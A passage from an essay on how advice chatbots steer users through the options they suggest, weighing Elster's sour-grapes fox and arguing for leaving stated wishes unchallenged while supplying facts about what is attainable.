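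Suggesting unusual options also steers users. Only one of the five options in the new answer is to accept the job as offered, so a user might reasonably conclude that the chatbot is against the move. If every chatbot suggested remote work to everyone, that would become a new default, and employers would soon have a standard way to refuse the request. A chatbot can limit its influence by mentioning an alternative once, along with its drawbacks, and dropping it if the user isn't interested. Even then, the developer has decided which alternatives the chatbot mentions.

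The most difficult objection concerns values. Elster's fox stops wanting grapes because he can't reach them. A questionnaire would record only that he doesn't care for them, and advice based on his answers would never mention them again. But a chatbot that doubted what users said about their own wishes would be insulting, and it would be doing what OpenAI warns against, deciding privately what they really want. A chatbot could instead leave those wishes unchallenged and supply facts about what is attainable. If someone says that nursing was never for them, it needn't argue, but if they add that nobody retrains at their age, it can tell them that people do.
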